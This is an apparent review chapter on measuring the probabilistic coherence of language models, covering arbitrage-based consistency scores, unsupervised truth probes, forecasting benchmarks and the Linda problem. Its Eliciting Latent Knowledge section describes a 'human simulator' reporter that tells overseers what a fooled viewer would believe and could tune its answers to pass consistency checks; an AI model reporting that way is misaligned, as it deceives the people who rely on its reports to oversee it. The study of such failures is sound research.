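The purpose was to decide whether it was worth training models to be more coherent. Dragonevskiy had decided in advance that if the median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 for every model, there was too little incoherence to justify the training. The median was below 0.05 for all four models. The later rows of the table come from an analysis made after that result, using only the yes-or-no and true-or-false formats.

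| Guaranteed profit | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, main test | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.0001 | 0.019 |
| Median, negation in Russian | 0.472 | 0.177 | 0.038 | 0.052 |
| Median, negation in English | 0.165 | 0.001 | 0.105 | 0.117 |
| Mean, same statement in both formats | 0.151 | 0.021 | 0.064 | 0.070 |
| Share of statements above 0.25 between formats | 25.0% | 4.0% | 13.3% | 7.5% |

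The main test combined negation with three easier patterns: paraphrase, conjunction and transitivity (if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C). A model that answered "yes" with complete certainty every time would pass all three easier patterns. It would fail only on negation, with a profit of 0.5, the maximum for a negation pair. Most of the groups tested the easier patterns, so the median hid much of the inconsistency.

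To see how certain the answers were, Dragonevskiy added an informativeness score:

1 − H(p)/H(0.5), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, and it is largest at p = 0.5. The score is therefore 0 for an answer of 50%, about 0.53 for 90%, about 0.92 for 99%, and 1 for 0% or 100%.

The 7B model scored about 1.0 almost everywhere. Even at the tenth percentile, its scores were between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the pattern. A score of 0.70 means an answer of about 95% or 5%. The 3B model was also near the ceiling, while the 1.5B model mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The larger Qwen models looked more coherent at least partly because they were more certain.

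The score's name is a little misleading, since a model can be certain without knowing anything. Comparing scores on real and invented subjects is more informative. SmolLM3 scored 0.34 to 0.48 higher on real subjects, as a model should if it is confident only about subjects it could know something about. Dragonevskiy suspects that the Qwen models are so certain because of how their developer trained them on human feedback, but a comparison with only one model from outside the family is weak evidence for that.

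Asking the same question in another format exposed some of the unfounded certainty. If a model gives a statement two different probabilities, a trader can buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one. With a total stake of 1, the profit is half the gap between them. The mean profit was 0.151 for the 1.5B model and 0.064 for the 7B model, so the average gaps were about 30 and 13 percentage points.

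The 7B model was inconsistent mainly on a few subjects. On negation and paraphrase bets, the median profit was 0.000 for capitals and for people's ages, but 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers. A profit that close to 0.5 requires two answers, each near 0% or 100%, that cannot both be right. The model had probably not learned the heights and lengths, but gave extreme answers anyway.

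These results need caution because the two formats also differ in language, so part of the gap may reflect what the models learned from Russian and English texts. Reading probabilities from the first piece of an answer can also mislead. Dragonevskiy threw out a first run because one of the answer letters matched the start of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the results. The models tested are also far smaller than the ones most people use.

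### A coherent answer to a different question

Dragonevskiy also suggests how a model could be coherent within each format but incoherent between them. In the example, a body of text is by two authors who write equally often, and one always asserts a claim that the other always denies. Each has a preferred style, and a text in the first author's preferred style is by that author with probability (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ measures how strongly style and author are correlated.

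A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of (1 + ρ)/2 in the first style and (1 − ρ)/2 in the second. If ρ is 0.4, these are 70% and 30%. In either style, the model gives the denial the remaining probability, so it passes the negation check. The 70% is the chance that the first author is writing, which has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Training on more text of the same kind would not change these probabilities, because the model already predicts that text perfectly. A tester who used only one style would not see that the model's answer depends on style.

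The example is deliberately simple, and Dragonevskiy acknowledges that matching it to the measured gaps afterwards does not test it. But the example does show that answers can be coherent because they are all about the same thing, even if the tester asked about something else.

### Searching a model for consistent features

The same problem arose when researchers tried to find out what models know without relying on what they write. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used a consistency check to search these activations for something that behaves like truth.

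For each yes-no question, they prepared two texts, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No", and recorded the activations for both. They subtracted the average for each kind of text, so that the difference between the two words themselves would not dominate. They then trained a probe, a small formula that turns activations into a probability that the text is true. They had no answer key to train it on. Their method, contrast-consistent search, picks the probe with the smallest average value of

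[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

where p⁺ is the probe's probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ is its probability for the "No" text.

The first term is the negation check. A probe that always gave 0.5 would satisfy it, so the researchers added the second term, which gives that probe a penalty of 0.25 per question. The second term would not work alone either, because a probe could satisfy it by giving 0 to both texts. Both terms are zero only when the probe gives 1 to one text and 0 to the other.

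Burns and colleagues argued that truth has this structure and that few other features in a language model are likely to share it. Across ten datasets and five models, their probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one label. Probes trained with an answer key reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model remained high, at 83.8%.

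A probe that gets every question backwards has exactly the same loss as one that gets every question right, so the method can't tell them apart. The paper acknowledges this and reports whichever reading is more accurate, which requires an answer key. It suggests that questions joined by "and" could show which reading is correct without one.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-no feature of the questions can achieve a perfect loss, not just truth and its reversal. Let h be 1 for questions that have the feature and 0 for the others, and let the probe give p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. A probe that reported whether each question had an even number of letters would therefore score as well as one that reported the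 truth.

They also proved a version for probes that are less than certain. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ on those questions reverses the probe's answers to them but leaves the first term of the loss unchanged. The second term is also unchanged if it treats high and low probabilities alike, as it does in the corrected loss that Farquhar and colleagues used. In that case, for any pattern of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers and has the same loss as the original.

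The proofs show that such probes are possible, but training might still favour probes that track the truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what the method finds in practice. They took prompts asking Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether a film review was positive or negative, and randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of them instead identified the added word every time.

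Few real datasets contain anything as odd as that, so the researchers tried inserting an opinion into each prompt. It was a randomly chosen verdict on the review from Alice, a character introduced as an expert on reviews. The probes predicted Alice's verdict instead of the tone of the review. The researchers also point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's verdict matched the one at the end of the prompt.

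A further experiment avoids that difficulty because its prompts never gave Alice's answer to the question being tested. They only showed her sorting texts by topic. She sorted them correctly, except that she gave wrong answers for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then gave the wrong answers Alice would have given about companies, while staying accurate on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values. Other methods that work without an answer key mostly stayed accurate in this experiment.

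The consistency condition may not have contributed much to the original success either. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, does not use consistency. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, it reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for their own method. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed more often than their accuracy alone would explain.

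*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) later extended the criticism to more methods and more natural data. It used left-leaning and right-leaning political statements that fact-checkers had rated for accuracy. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead of by truth. Combining several probes, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped only partly, and no technique was reliable.

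Human answers can also pass a consistency check and still often be wrong. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a comparison task on which pretrained models far outperform people. The human labels never ranked both A above B and B above A, but they were right on only 60% of the test set.

### The human simulator

A model that answers from some person's point of view is especially worrying when that person also checks its answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explore this in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, works out what will happen and what a camera will show. Another, the reporter, answers people's questions about what will happen. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to judge.

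Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. The first, which the report calls the direct translator, puts the predictor's internal picture of events into words. The second, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from only the predicted video and the system's actions, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers when a thief replaces the diamond and tampers with the camera so well that no viewer could tell. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that the diamond is there, that nobody has taken it and that the camera is working. The simulator's three answers are fully consistent with each other because they all describe what a fooled viewer would believe.

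Christiano and colleagues considered consistency as a remedy. A human simulator may look consistent within each case and still leave odd patterns across many cases. Suppose a harmless-looking action often leads to tampering. After it, the predictor gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the system really stops the thief, so the diamond looks safe on camera about half the time. A human viewer who doesn't know about this connection considers tampering and real protection equally likely explanations.

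Each time the diamond looks safe, the human simulator therefore divides its probability evenly between tampering and a real defence. Over all the cases with this action, it gives each about a 25% chance but almost never reports both together. If the two were independent, it would report both about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports 49% and 1%, without this negative correlation. A tester could penalize the correlation without knowing what happened in any single case.

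Christiano and colleagues then argue against their own proposal. A reporter trained under such a penalty could learn to look consistent under whatever checks a human can apply. It could start from the human simulator's answers, find where a check would look for a telltale correlation, and adjust the answers to remove it. The researchers suspect that some strategy of this kind always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to establish the truth, and people usually need other grounds, such as simplicity, to choose between several consistent stories.

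Whether training would find the strategy depends on how much computation it takes. The checks rely on the human's model of the world, which may be much simpler than the predictor's, so fooling them could take less computation than translating the predictor's model honestly. The authors call this argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some consistency check would make answering honestly take less computation than fooling the check.

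Follow-up work by the Alignment Research Center found similar ways around other proposals. Some would reward a reporter for answers that are hard to predict or that change with the predictor's internal state. *ELK prize results* argues that the reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers, pick any possible world that fits the video, and answer from that. It would then be a single-outcome forecaster with a plausible outcome. Another proposal would install extra sensors without telling the reporter. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* argues that a capable system might infer that the sensors exist, predict all their readings, and work out what a person would conclude from the full set.

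### How far a wider range of checks helps

Paleka and colleagues respond to the problem of constant 50% answers by arguing that a forecaster would struggle to be consistent across many different checks without a consistent model of the world. They expect this but did not test it directly. Their argument is convincing for some of the cases here but not for others.

The 50% forecaster fails as soon as the tester includes But, Cond or a set of ranges that covers every outcome. A tester can also reject forecasters whose answers hardly vary. The And check can detect probes that follow arbitrary features such as "Banana" and "Shed". Suppose the added word decides such a probe's answers to P, to Q and to "P and Q", and the tester chooses the three words at random. Only four of the eight possible combinations of answers satisfy the And check, so the probe would fail half the time.

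The forecaster that treats everything as a coin flip is harder to detect because it passes all ten checks with no model of the world. More checks of the same kind will not expose it as long as the wording shows how the questions are related. The tester has to hide the relation or ask about events whose connection depends on facts about the world.

The reply does not help with certainty in a single outcome or with the human simulator, because both involve a consistent model of the world. The first model may be wrong, and the second represents the world as somebody else sees it. Dragonevskiy gives the example of a coherent flat-earther, whom no set of purely logical bets can exploit. Farquhar and colleagues likewise expect that methods with more consistency conditions would avoid distractions like "Banana" but could still pick up the beliefs of a simulated person, since beliefs have much the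 same structure as knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Burns for working around this problem. If a model contains only a few features that behave like truth, researchers could list them all and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each of those sets of beliefs could appear on the list.

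A consistency check might catch a model that imitates a person because, as Andrews and Sarkar note, incoherent probability judgments are well documented in humans. A faithful imitation would reproduce those mistakes, and a linear program might find a Dutch book that the person would never notice. If the model instead imitated someone whose beliefs were false but coherent, there would be no Dutch book to find. To distinguish that model from one that reports what it knows, the tester would need questions that the imitated person would get wrong and whose right answers are available from another source.

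## Seeing or reconstructing the related question

A model that sees both halves of a negation pair in one prompt needs only one estimate. It can put the chance of rain at 40%, subtract from 100%, and answer 60% for no rain. The two answers would be just as consistent if the 40% were a random number. Other relations need only a little more arithmetic. If a prompt asks for the probability of P, of Q given P, and of P and Q together, the model can make up the first two and multiply them to get the third, and its answers will pass the Cond check.

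Asking two related questions in separate sessions keeps the model from seeing them together, but it can sometimes work out the missing one. Given only "Will it rain on Saturday?", the model can write out the opposite question, estimate both probabilities and reconcile them before answering. Suppose its first estimates are 50% for rain and 60% for no rain. The second estimate implies a 40% chance of rain, so the model averages 50% and 40% and answers 45%. In another session, it receives the question about no rain, makes the same two estimates and answers 55%. The answers sum to 100% even though neither session had access to the other. A model whose first estimates were 90% for rain and 90% for no rain would also pass, with answers of 50% and 50%.

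Reconstructing the related question works only if both sessions arrive at the same pair of questions and judge it the same way. Fluri and colleagues point out that it can fail if the two questions are not natural opposites, or if the model judges the pair differently depending on which question it received.

Whether a model can reconstruct the related question also depends on how the questions are related. A model asked whether it will rain on Saturday can work out the opposite question, but it can't tell that the tester will also ask about Sunday. Paleka and colleagues note that only two of their ten checks, Negation and Paraphrase, generate the related question from a single question by a fixed procedure. For the others, the tester has to add further questions. A model asked whether it will rain on both days can still write out the question about each day, but it can't foresee the question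 about both days if it is asked only about Saturday.

### Telling a model to write the opposite question

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tried this method on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They told the model that it was being tested for consistency under negation. They asked it to start by deriving the opposite question, and to make sure that if it answered p to the original, it would answer 1 − p to the opposite. The prompt included one worked example, which used the Senate pair.

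The researchers expected the instruction to help with negation. They wanted to know whether it would also help with other checks, because developers can test and train against only a limited number of them. They therefore used the same prompt on paraphrases and on Bayes' rule, which requires that

P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A).

In one example, A is the event that the Republican Party wins the 2024 presidential election, and B is the event that it wins the popular vote. The table shows the share of strong violations, first with the ordinary prompt and then with the negation prompt. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

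| Model | Temperature | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 10.9% → 2.9% | 12.5% → 17.3% | 58.8% → 68.6% |
| GPT-4 | 0.5 | 8.6% → 4.6% | 14.4% → 9.6% | 74.5% → 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0 | 52.6% → 37.1% | 30.8% → 41.3% | 68.6% → 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.5 | 58.9% → 36.0% | 22.1% → 26.0% | 64.7% → 45.1% |

Results on the negation check improved in every row. At temperature 0, GPT-4 became worse at the other two checks, and the researchers took the paraphrase result as "a small bit of evidence" that improving one check does not improve consistency in general. This evidence is very weak, because GPT-4 improved on all three checks at temperature 0.5 and the test sets were small. At temperature 0, GPT-4's strong negation violations fell from 19 to 5 out of 175 pairs, while violations rose by five on each of the other two checks, out of 104 sets of paraphrases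 and 51 sets of Bayes questions.

Some of GPT-3.5-turbo's improvement may have come from reading the questions more accurately. Many of its worst violations occurred because it overlooked the word "not" or gave the probability of the opposite event. Writing out both questions could correct these mistakes. GPT-4 did not have this problem on these questions.

A similar prompt for paraphrases did not work. It told the model to reduce each question to a short standard version and answer that instead. GPT-4's strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 14.4% at temperature 0 and stayed at 14.4% at temperature 0.5. One reason was that the model did not always reduce different wordings to the same version. A question usually has one obvious opposite but many possible short versions, so two sessions are less likely to produce the same one.

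Both models are now obsolete, and the percentages are of historical interest only.

### Correcting forecasts with related questions

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, which generates related questions automatically instead of relying on the model to follow an instruction. Given a question, it generates the others needed for a chosen check and asks an ordinary model for a probability for each. It then finds the coherent probabilities that a trader would move the prices to under the arbitrage metric. It returns the corrected probability for the original question and discards the rest.

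The corrected forecasts can still be inconsistent with each other. Suppose the model gives a question 50%, a paraphrase of it 60%, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 70%. The system corrects the first answer to about 55%, using the 50% and the 60%, and the second to about 65%, using the 60% and the 70%. The two corrected answers are still ten points apart.

Applying the correction to its own output brings in more paraphrases, so the sets of answers used for neighbouring questions overlap more. Negation is easier because the opposite of the opposite is usually close to the original question. The researchers tested only a few versions because they estimated that four rounds with all ten checks would cost about $2,500 per question, even with the cheap model GPT-4o-mini.

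For the news questions, the table shows the share of question groups on which GPT-4o-mini and four corrected versions failed each check. The Negation and Paraphrase versions each apply their check for four rounds, and the combined version applies both. The ExpEvidence version makes four corrections in a row, each based on a new event that might affect the answer.

| Check | GPT-4o-mini | Negation version | Paraphrase version | Combined version | ExpEvidence version |
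|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 43% | 9% | 44% | 6% | 53% |
| Paraphrase | 27% | 17% | 3% | 2% | 18% |
| Consequence | 10% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| AndOr | 38% | 66% | 39% | 47% | 35% |
| And | 20% | 65% | 12% | 39% | 5% |
| Or | 13% | 4% | 9% | 2% | 9% |
| But | 75% | 91% | 79% | 97% | 68% |
| Cond | 88% | 96% | 95% | 98% | 87% |
| CondCond | 85% | 93% | 84% | 94% | 74% |
| ExpEvidence | 27% | 25% | 28% | 21% | 20% |
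| Average violation | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

The Negation version cut failures on the Negation check from 43% to 9%, but failures on the And check rose from 20% to 65%, and the average violation across all ten checks rose by half. A tester who used only negation pairs would have concluded that it was much more coherent than the original model.

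Correcting negation can break another check. Suppose a model gives 20% to rain on Saturday and 80% to no rain on Saturday, which need no correction because they sum to 100%. It gives 15% to rain on both Saturday and Sunday, but only 40% to the statement that it will not rain on both. These should also sum to 100%, so the system raises the chance of rain on both days to about 34%. That is higher than the 20% for Saturday alone, so the answers now fail the And check, which they passed before.

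The Negation version also became less accurate. Reconciling two answers can reduce their combined error while making the answer to the original question worse. Suppose the model gives 80% to rain and 60% to no rain, and it rains. The squared errors are 0.04 and 0.36, a total of 0.40. The second answer implies a 40% chance of rain, so averaging gives 60% for rain and 40% for no rain. The total squared error falls to 0.32, but the error on the question about rain rises from 0.04 to 0.16.

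The ExpEvidence version did better, reducing the average violation on all ten checks and improving the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.173. Paleka and colleagues had expected broad gains from this version because its forecasts take other events into account, but they concluded that the results gave no clear evidence of such gains. They also concluded that no version reliably improved accuracy or consistency on checks it wasn't built around. The Paraphrase version achieved almost the same Brier score, 0.175, without considering any new events, so averaging several noisy estimates may explain much of the improvement.

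### Asking about several events at once

Andrews and Sarkar measured how much a model's coherence depends on which questions it sees together. They chose 50 trading days at random from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each day, giving 100 stock-date pairs. For each pair, the model had to forecast the stock's next daily return from its previous 60. Most of these experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It was released before the first test date, so it can't have learned the outcomes in training.

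In the standard version of the experiment, each of the 14 events based on the four return ranges had its own session. The researchers repeated every question five times and calculated the guaranteed profit for each set of 14 answers.

The average profit was 0.0021. It was at least 0.001 for 48 of the 100 combinations and at least 0.01 for six. The model gave its answers to four decimal places, so rounding could account for at most 0.00005. Random variation was not the main cause either, because the model gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases, and averaging the five answers reduced the profit only modestly.

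They then changed one feature of the prompt at a time and kept the 14 events the same.

| Change to the prompt | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| An event and its complement together | Lower |
| Two loosely related events together | Higher |
| All 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Counts of the 60 past returns in each range | Lower |
| Instructions to count the past returns and then use judgment | Much higher |
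| The company's name | Higher |
| The company's name and a news headline | Much higher |
| An irrelevant remark | Higher for most remarks |

Both kinds of pairs put two questions in one prompt, but only the complementary pairs let the model calculate one answer directly from the other. Profit fell for the complementary pairs and rose for the loosely related ones, so the improvement on complementary pairs did not come simply from answering two questions at once.

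With all 14 events in one prompt, the remaining profit was about what rounding would produce. The model could estimate the four ranges and add them to get the other ten answers. Andrews and Sarkar take this as a sign that models may be able to forecast more coherently when something prompts them to reason across events. But they don't expect ordinary users to ask about 14 events at once, and they found strong evidence of incoherence when the model answered one question at a time.

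The counts probably helped in a similar way. They gave every session the same four numbers, which already form a coherent distribution. With the instructions, the model had to do the same calculation itself, counting the returns and then adjusting the result. Sessions could have counted or adjusted differently, which may be why the profit rose, although the experiment does not establish the reason.

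The separate answers were sensitive to irrelevant remarks, each a short note from the person requesting the forecast. Profit rose most when this person expressed optimism or wrote that "my gut says the probability is around 70%", but it also rose when they mentioned having had coffee or that their phone battery was at 70%. Andrews and Sarkar report that irrelevant details could increase incoherence by an order of magnitude.

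A small shift can produce an increase of that size. Suppose a model's answers are coherent until the remark about 70% moves each of them one-twentieth of the way towards 70%. Its probabilities for the four ranges would then sum to 109%, and a trader could guarantee a profit of about 0.022, roughly ten times the average in the standard experiment. A model that calculated every answer from one distribution could also change its forecast after such a remark, but its 14 answers would still be consistent with each other.

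Andrews and Sarkar tested these variations on only one model and one kind of question, so the effects may be larger or smaller with other models or questions.

### Near-perfect scores on Prophet Arena

Some reports of high consistency come from tests in which the model could see the related questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that takes its questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Each event contains several yes-or-no markets. A basketball championship, for example, might have one for each team.

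They calculated two consistency scores. Among events with exactly one winning outcome, the first score is the share for which the model's probabilities sum to about 1. The second is a version of the Consequence check for pairs of outcomes where one implies the other, such as bitcoin prices above $220,000 and above $200,000. It is the average share of such pairs that the model puts in the right order.

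All 21 model versions scored between 0.993 and 0.996 on the first measure. On the second, scores ranged from 0.901 for Grok-3-Mini to 0.999 for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. Yang and colleagues attribute these scores to "mature logical reasoning skills".

The paper's description of the procedure suggests that the models forecast all the markets in an event together, since each model received one shared context per event and produced a probability for every market in it. Separate prompts are also possible, because the formal definition of a forecast takes one market at a time. Either way, the models saw the related questions, because the shared context included current prices for all of an event's markets. Those prices were already roughly consistent with one another, so a model could score well by staying close to them, and most of the models did.

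The scores also don't separate good forecasters from bad ones. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score on the first measure, 0.996, but the worst Brier score of all the models, 0.303, which is worse than always answering 50%. Prophet Arena shows that models can keep probabilities consistent when they see them together, but not that their answers would agree if different people asked about each outcome separately.

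### Coherent in each context but not across them

Reconstructing the related question makes two sessions agree only if both start from the same estimates. In Dragonevskiy's example of the two authors, the estimates differ, since the model gives the claim a 70% probability when writing in the first author's style and 30% when writing in the second's.

If one person asks about the claim in the first style and another asks about its denial in the second, both get an answer of 70%, for a total of 140%.

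Deriving the opposite question would not help here. In the first session, the model would write out the denial, give it 30%, and confirm that 70% and 30% sum to 100%. In the second, it would do the same with the claim. Each session would pass its own check, but the final answers would still be 70% for the claim and 70% for its denial.

The gap between 70% and 30% allows a guaranteed profit of 0.2. (Dragonevskiy gives the profit as 0.4, because the theorem uses a whole bet on each side.)

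Dragonevskiy argues that the style of a question should not change the model's answer, because the person asking chooses the style freely and that choice is not evidence about whether the claim is true. This answers the objection that the model is doing nothing wrong, since style in its training texts is evidence about who is writing and a good predictor should use it. Training to predict text never compares the answers to one question asked in two styles, so it does not train the model to make them equal.

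The reply is convincing as long as the two versions of the question mean the same thing. If a change of style also changes what a reader would think the question is about, different answers may be justified. Testers should vary the style and format as well as the session.

### Is deriving the related question good reasoning?

A defender of these methods could say that a careful forecaster should write out the opposite question. Considering how an event might fail to happen can bring up evidence that the original wording did not suggest. On this view, a pass is valid even if the model reconstructed the related question to get it.

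Some evidence supports this. Yang and colleagues asked five models for the probability of "yes" and the probability of "no", then averaged the first answer with 1 minus the second. On 100 events, this improved the Brier scores of four of the five models. GPT-5's score improved from 0.165 to 0.158, for example, while Llama 4 Scout's worsened from 0.196 to 0.203. These changes are within the normal uncertainty of about 0.01.

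Other results are mixed. Dragonevskiy moved a small model's answers to the nearest coherent values. Accuracy on negation pairs rose from 52.7% to 61.2%, but accuracy on paraphrases fell from 50.0% to 46.8%. ArbitrageForecaster's Negation version also became less accurate. Averaging helps when both estimates contain useful information and their errors partly cancel, but it can hurt when one estimate is much worse than the other.

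Deriving the related question can therefore be good reasoning, but it makes a pass less informative because the last step forces the two answers to agree, even if the estimates behind them are poor. To find out whether the model has a coherent picture of the subject, a tester has to check relations that this step does not enforce.

To test whether the improvement transfers to other checks, a tester could tell a model to derive the opposite of each question and then count violations on And, Cond and sets of ranges, with every question in its own session. If considering the opposite improves the model's underlying estimates, violations should fall on these checks too. If it only makes complementary answers match, violations should stay the same or rise, as they did on And and Cond for ArbitrageForecaster's Negation version.

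Averaging any set of noisy estimates can improve results on many checks at once, so the tester should compare the method with one that asks the original question the same number of times and averages the answers. The tester should also measure accuracy on questions with known outcomes, because a model that moved all its answers towards 50% would do better on several checks while becoming less informative. The number of questions has to be much larger than 51, so that five extra violations aren't mistaken for a pattern.

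The stock experiment by Andrews and Sarkar could be used for a version of this test. Asking about complementary events together reduced the guaranteed profit over all 14 events, but that profit depends on the worst inconsistency in the set, so it may have fallen just because complementary answers now matched. A tester could recalculate it using one event from each of the seven complementary pairs, such as the four single ranges and the three two-range events that include the lowest range. No two of these seven events are complements, but their probabilities must still add up. For instance, each two-range event must be as probable as its two single ranges combined. If asking about complements together also reduced the profit on this smaller set, the benefit would have spread beyond the relation visible in the prompt.

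## Recognizing a familiar problem or a test

A model doesn't have to reconstruct a related question if it has seen the problem before and learned how the answers should relate to each other. It may also recognize that it is being tested, even when the problem is new. Researchers have studied these two kinds of recognition separately, mostly using questions whose answers the researchers already knew.

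### The Linda problem

In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda to people as an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. People tended to choose the second.

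That answer breaks the conjunction rule, which is the upper limit in the And check. Under this rule, two things can't be more probable together than either is alone.

Suppose 1,000 women fit the description, 20 of them are bank tellers, and 18 of those 20 are feminists. The chance that Linda is a bank teller is then 2%, and the chance that she is a feminist bank teller is 1.8%. Even if all 20 bank tellers were feminists, the second chance would only equal the first.

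A tester can mark the answer without knowing anything about Linda, so the problem works like a consistency check. But it is one of the most widely discussed problems in psychology, so a model's training data probably contains the right answer many times.

The problem's details can also mislead a model, as they mislead people. *Meaningless is better* (Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr, 2024) used a version about a woman in a colourful coat reading in a café, with the options that she is an artist or that she is an artist who likes to read. GPT-3.5 and other models of that period broke the conjunction rule less often when the suggestive words were replaced with meaningless codes. The options became "X is b321" and "X is b321 who 4l5i", which show little except that one contains the other. A model that passes the coded version may still fail when options with the same logical relation are part of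 a story.

### Changing Linda to Bob

*A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that solved such problems were reasoning or responding to familiar words. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model has token bias if its answers shift in a predictable direction when a problem's wording changes but its logic stays the same.

The researchers wrote each prompt in an original and an altered version. Let n₁₂ be the number of problems a model solved only in the original version, and n₂₁ the number it solved only in the altered version. If the alteration makes no difference, each of these problems is equally likely to fall in either group. The researchers measured the imbalance with McNemar's test:

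z = (n₂₁ − n₁₂) / √(n₂₁ + n₁₂).

A value far from zero is unlikely to be due to chance. Problems with the same result in both versions don't affect it.

In one experiment, the model saw a worked example before each of 500 new conjunction problems. The example was either the Linda problem or the same problem rewritten to be about someone called Bob. The last column of the table shows how much accuracy changed when Bob replaced Linda.

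| Model | Solved only with Linda | Solved only with Bob | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 164 | 18 | −29.2 points |
| GPT-4-turbo | 110 | 13 | −19.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 18 | +0.8 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 157 | 73 | −16.8 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 162 | 9 | −30.6 points |
| Llama 2 70B | 62 | 48 | −2.8 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 241 | 33 | −41.6 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 253 | 18 | −47.0 points |
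| Mistral Large | 286 | 18 | −53.6 points |

For GPT-4-turbo, z is (13 − 110)/√123, or about −8.7. The change was not significant for GPT-4o or Llama 2 70B. But when the prompt also told GPT-4o to think step by step, it solved 64 problems only with Linda and 22 only with Bob, a significant difference.

These results show that the example's wording affected many answers, but they don't show that every correct answer depended on it. GPT-4-turbo got the same result with either example on 377 of the 500 problems.

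A second experiment replaced a tempting detail with an irrelevant one. One problem described a community leader devoted to preserving his cultural heritage, and asked whether he was more likely to work in law enforcement or to both work in law enforcement and take part in cultural preservation. The altered version replaced taking part in cultural preservation with learning the ukulele. Without worked examples, GPT-4o solved 360 of 400 problems only in the altered version and 5 only in the original. With three worked examples, those numbers fell to 1 and 0, and its accuracy was close to 100% on both versions. Claude 3 Opus was still sensitive to the change with three examples, solving 140 problems only in the altered version and 9 only in the original.

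Some other effects were weaker. Replacing a celebrity's name with an ordinary one made a significant difference in only 19 of 54 combinations of model and prompting method. All of these models are now obsolete, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

### Classic puzzles in disguise

Newer models do very well on the classic problems, but familiarity still seems to help them. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight models from eight companies, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek V3.2. They ran each model with and without step-by-step reasoning, making 16 configurations, and asked every question four times.

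The language models tested averaged 96% accuracy on 50 textbook exercises but only 59% on 20 problems chosen because intuition tends to give the wrong answer. The best configuration, GPT-5.4 with reasoning, reached 84% on those 20. The models also attempted well-known paradoxes and disguised versions that kept the mathematics but changed the story. They solved the familiar versions almost perfectly, apart from Simpson's paradox. Their accuracy fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised versions, and configurations without reasoning had the worst results.

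A disguised problem may be harder for reasons other than unfamiliarity, such as a longer or more confusing story. Avena and colleagues left one problem out of the comparison because its new version required a different amount of thought. Stronger models also sometimes named the original puzzle despite the disguise. The 20% figure is therefore only a rough estimate of how much recognition helped.

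One of the altered problems gives clearer evidence because recognition leads to the wrong answer. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, which hide a car and two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat. Switching to the remaining door wins the car with probability 2/3.

In the altered version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable "golden" sheep, and the contestant wants the golden one. After the contestant chooses a door, the host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens another door that hides a sheep, picking at random if there are two. The host reveals the ordinary sheep.

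| Behind the contestant's door | Chance at the start | Chance that the host then shows the ordinary sheep | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
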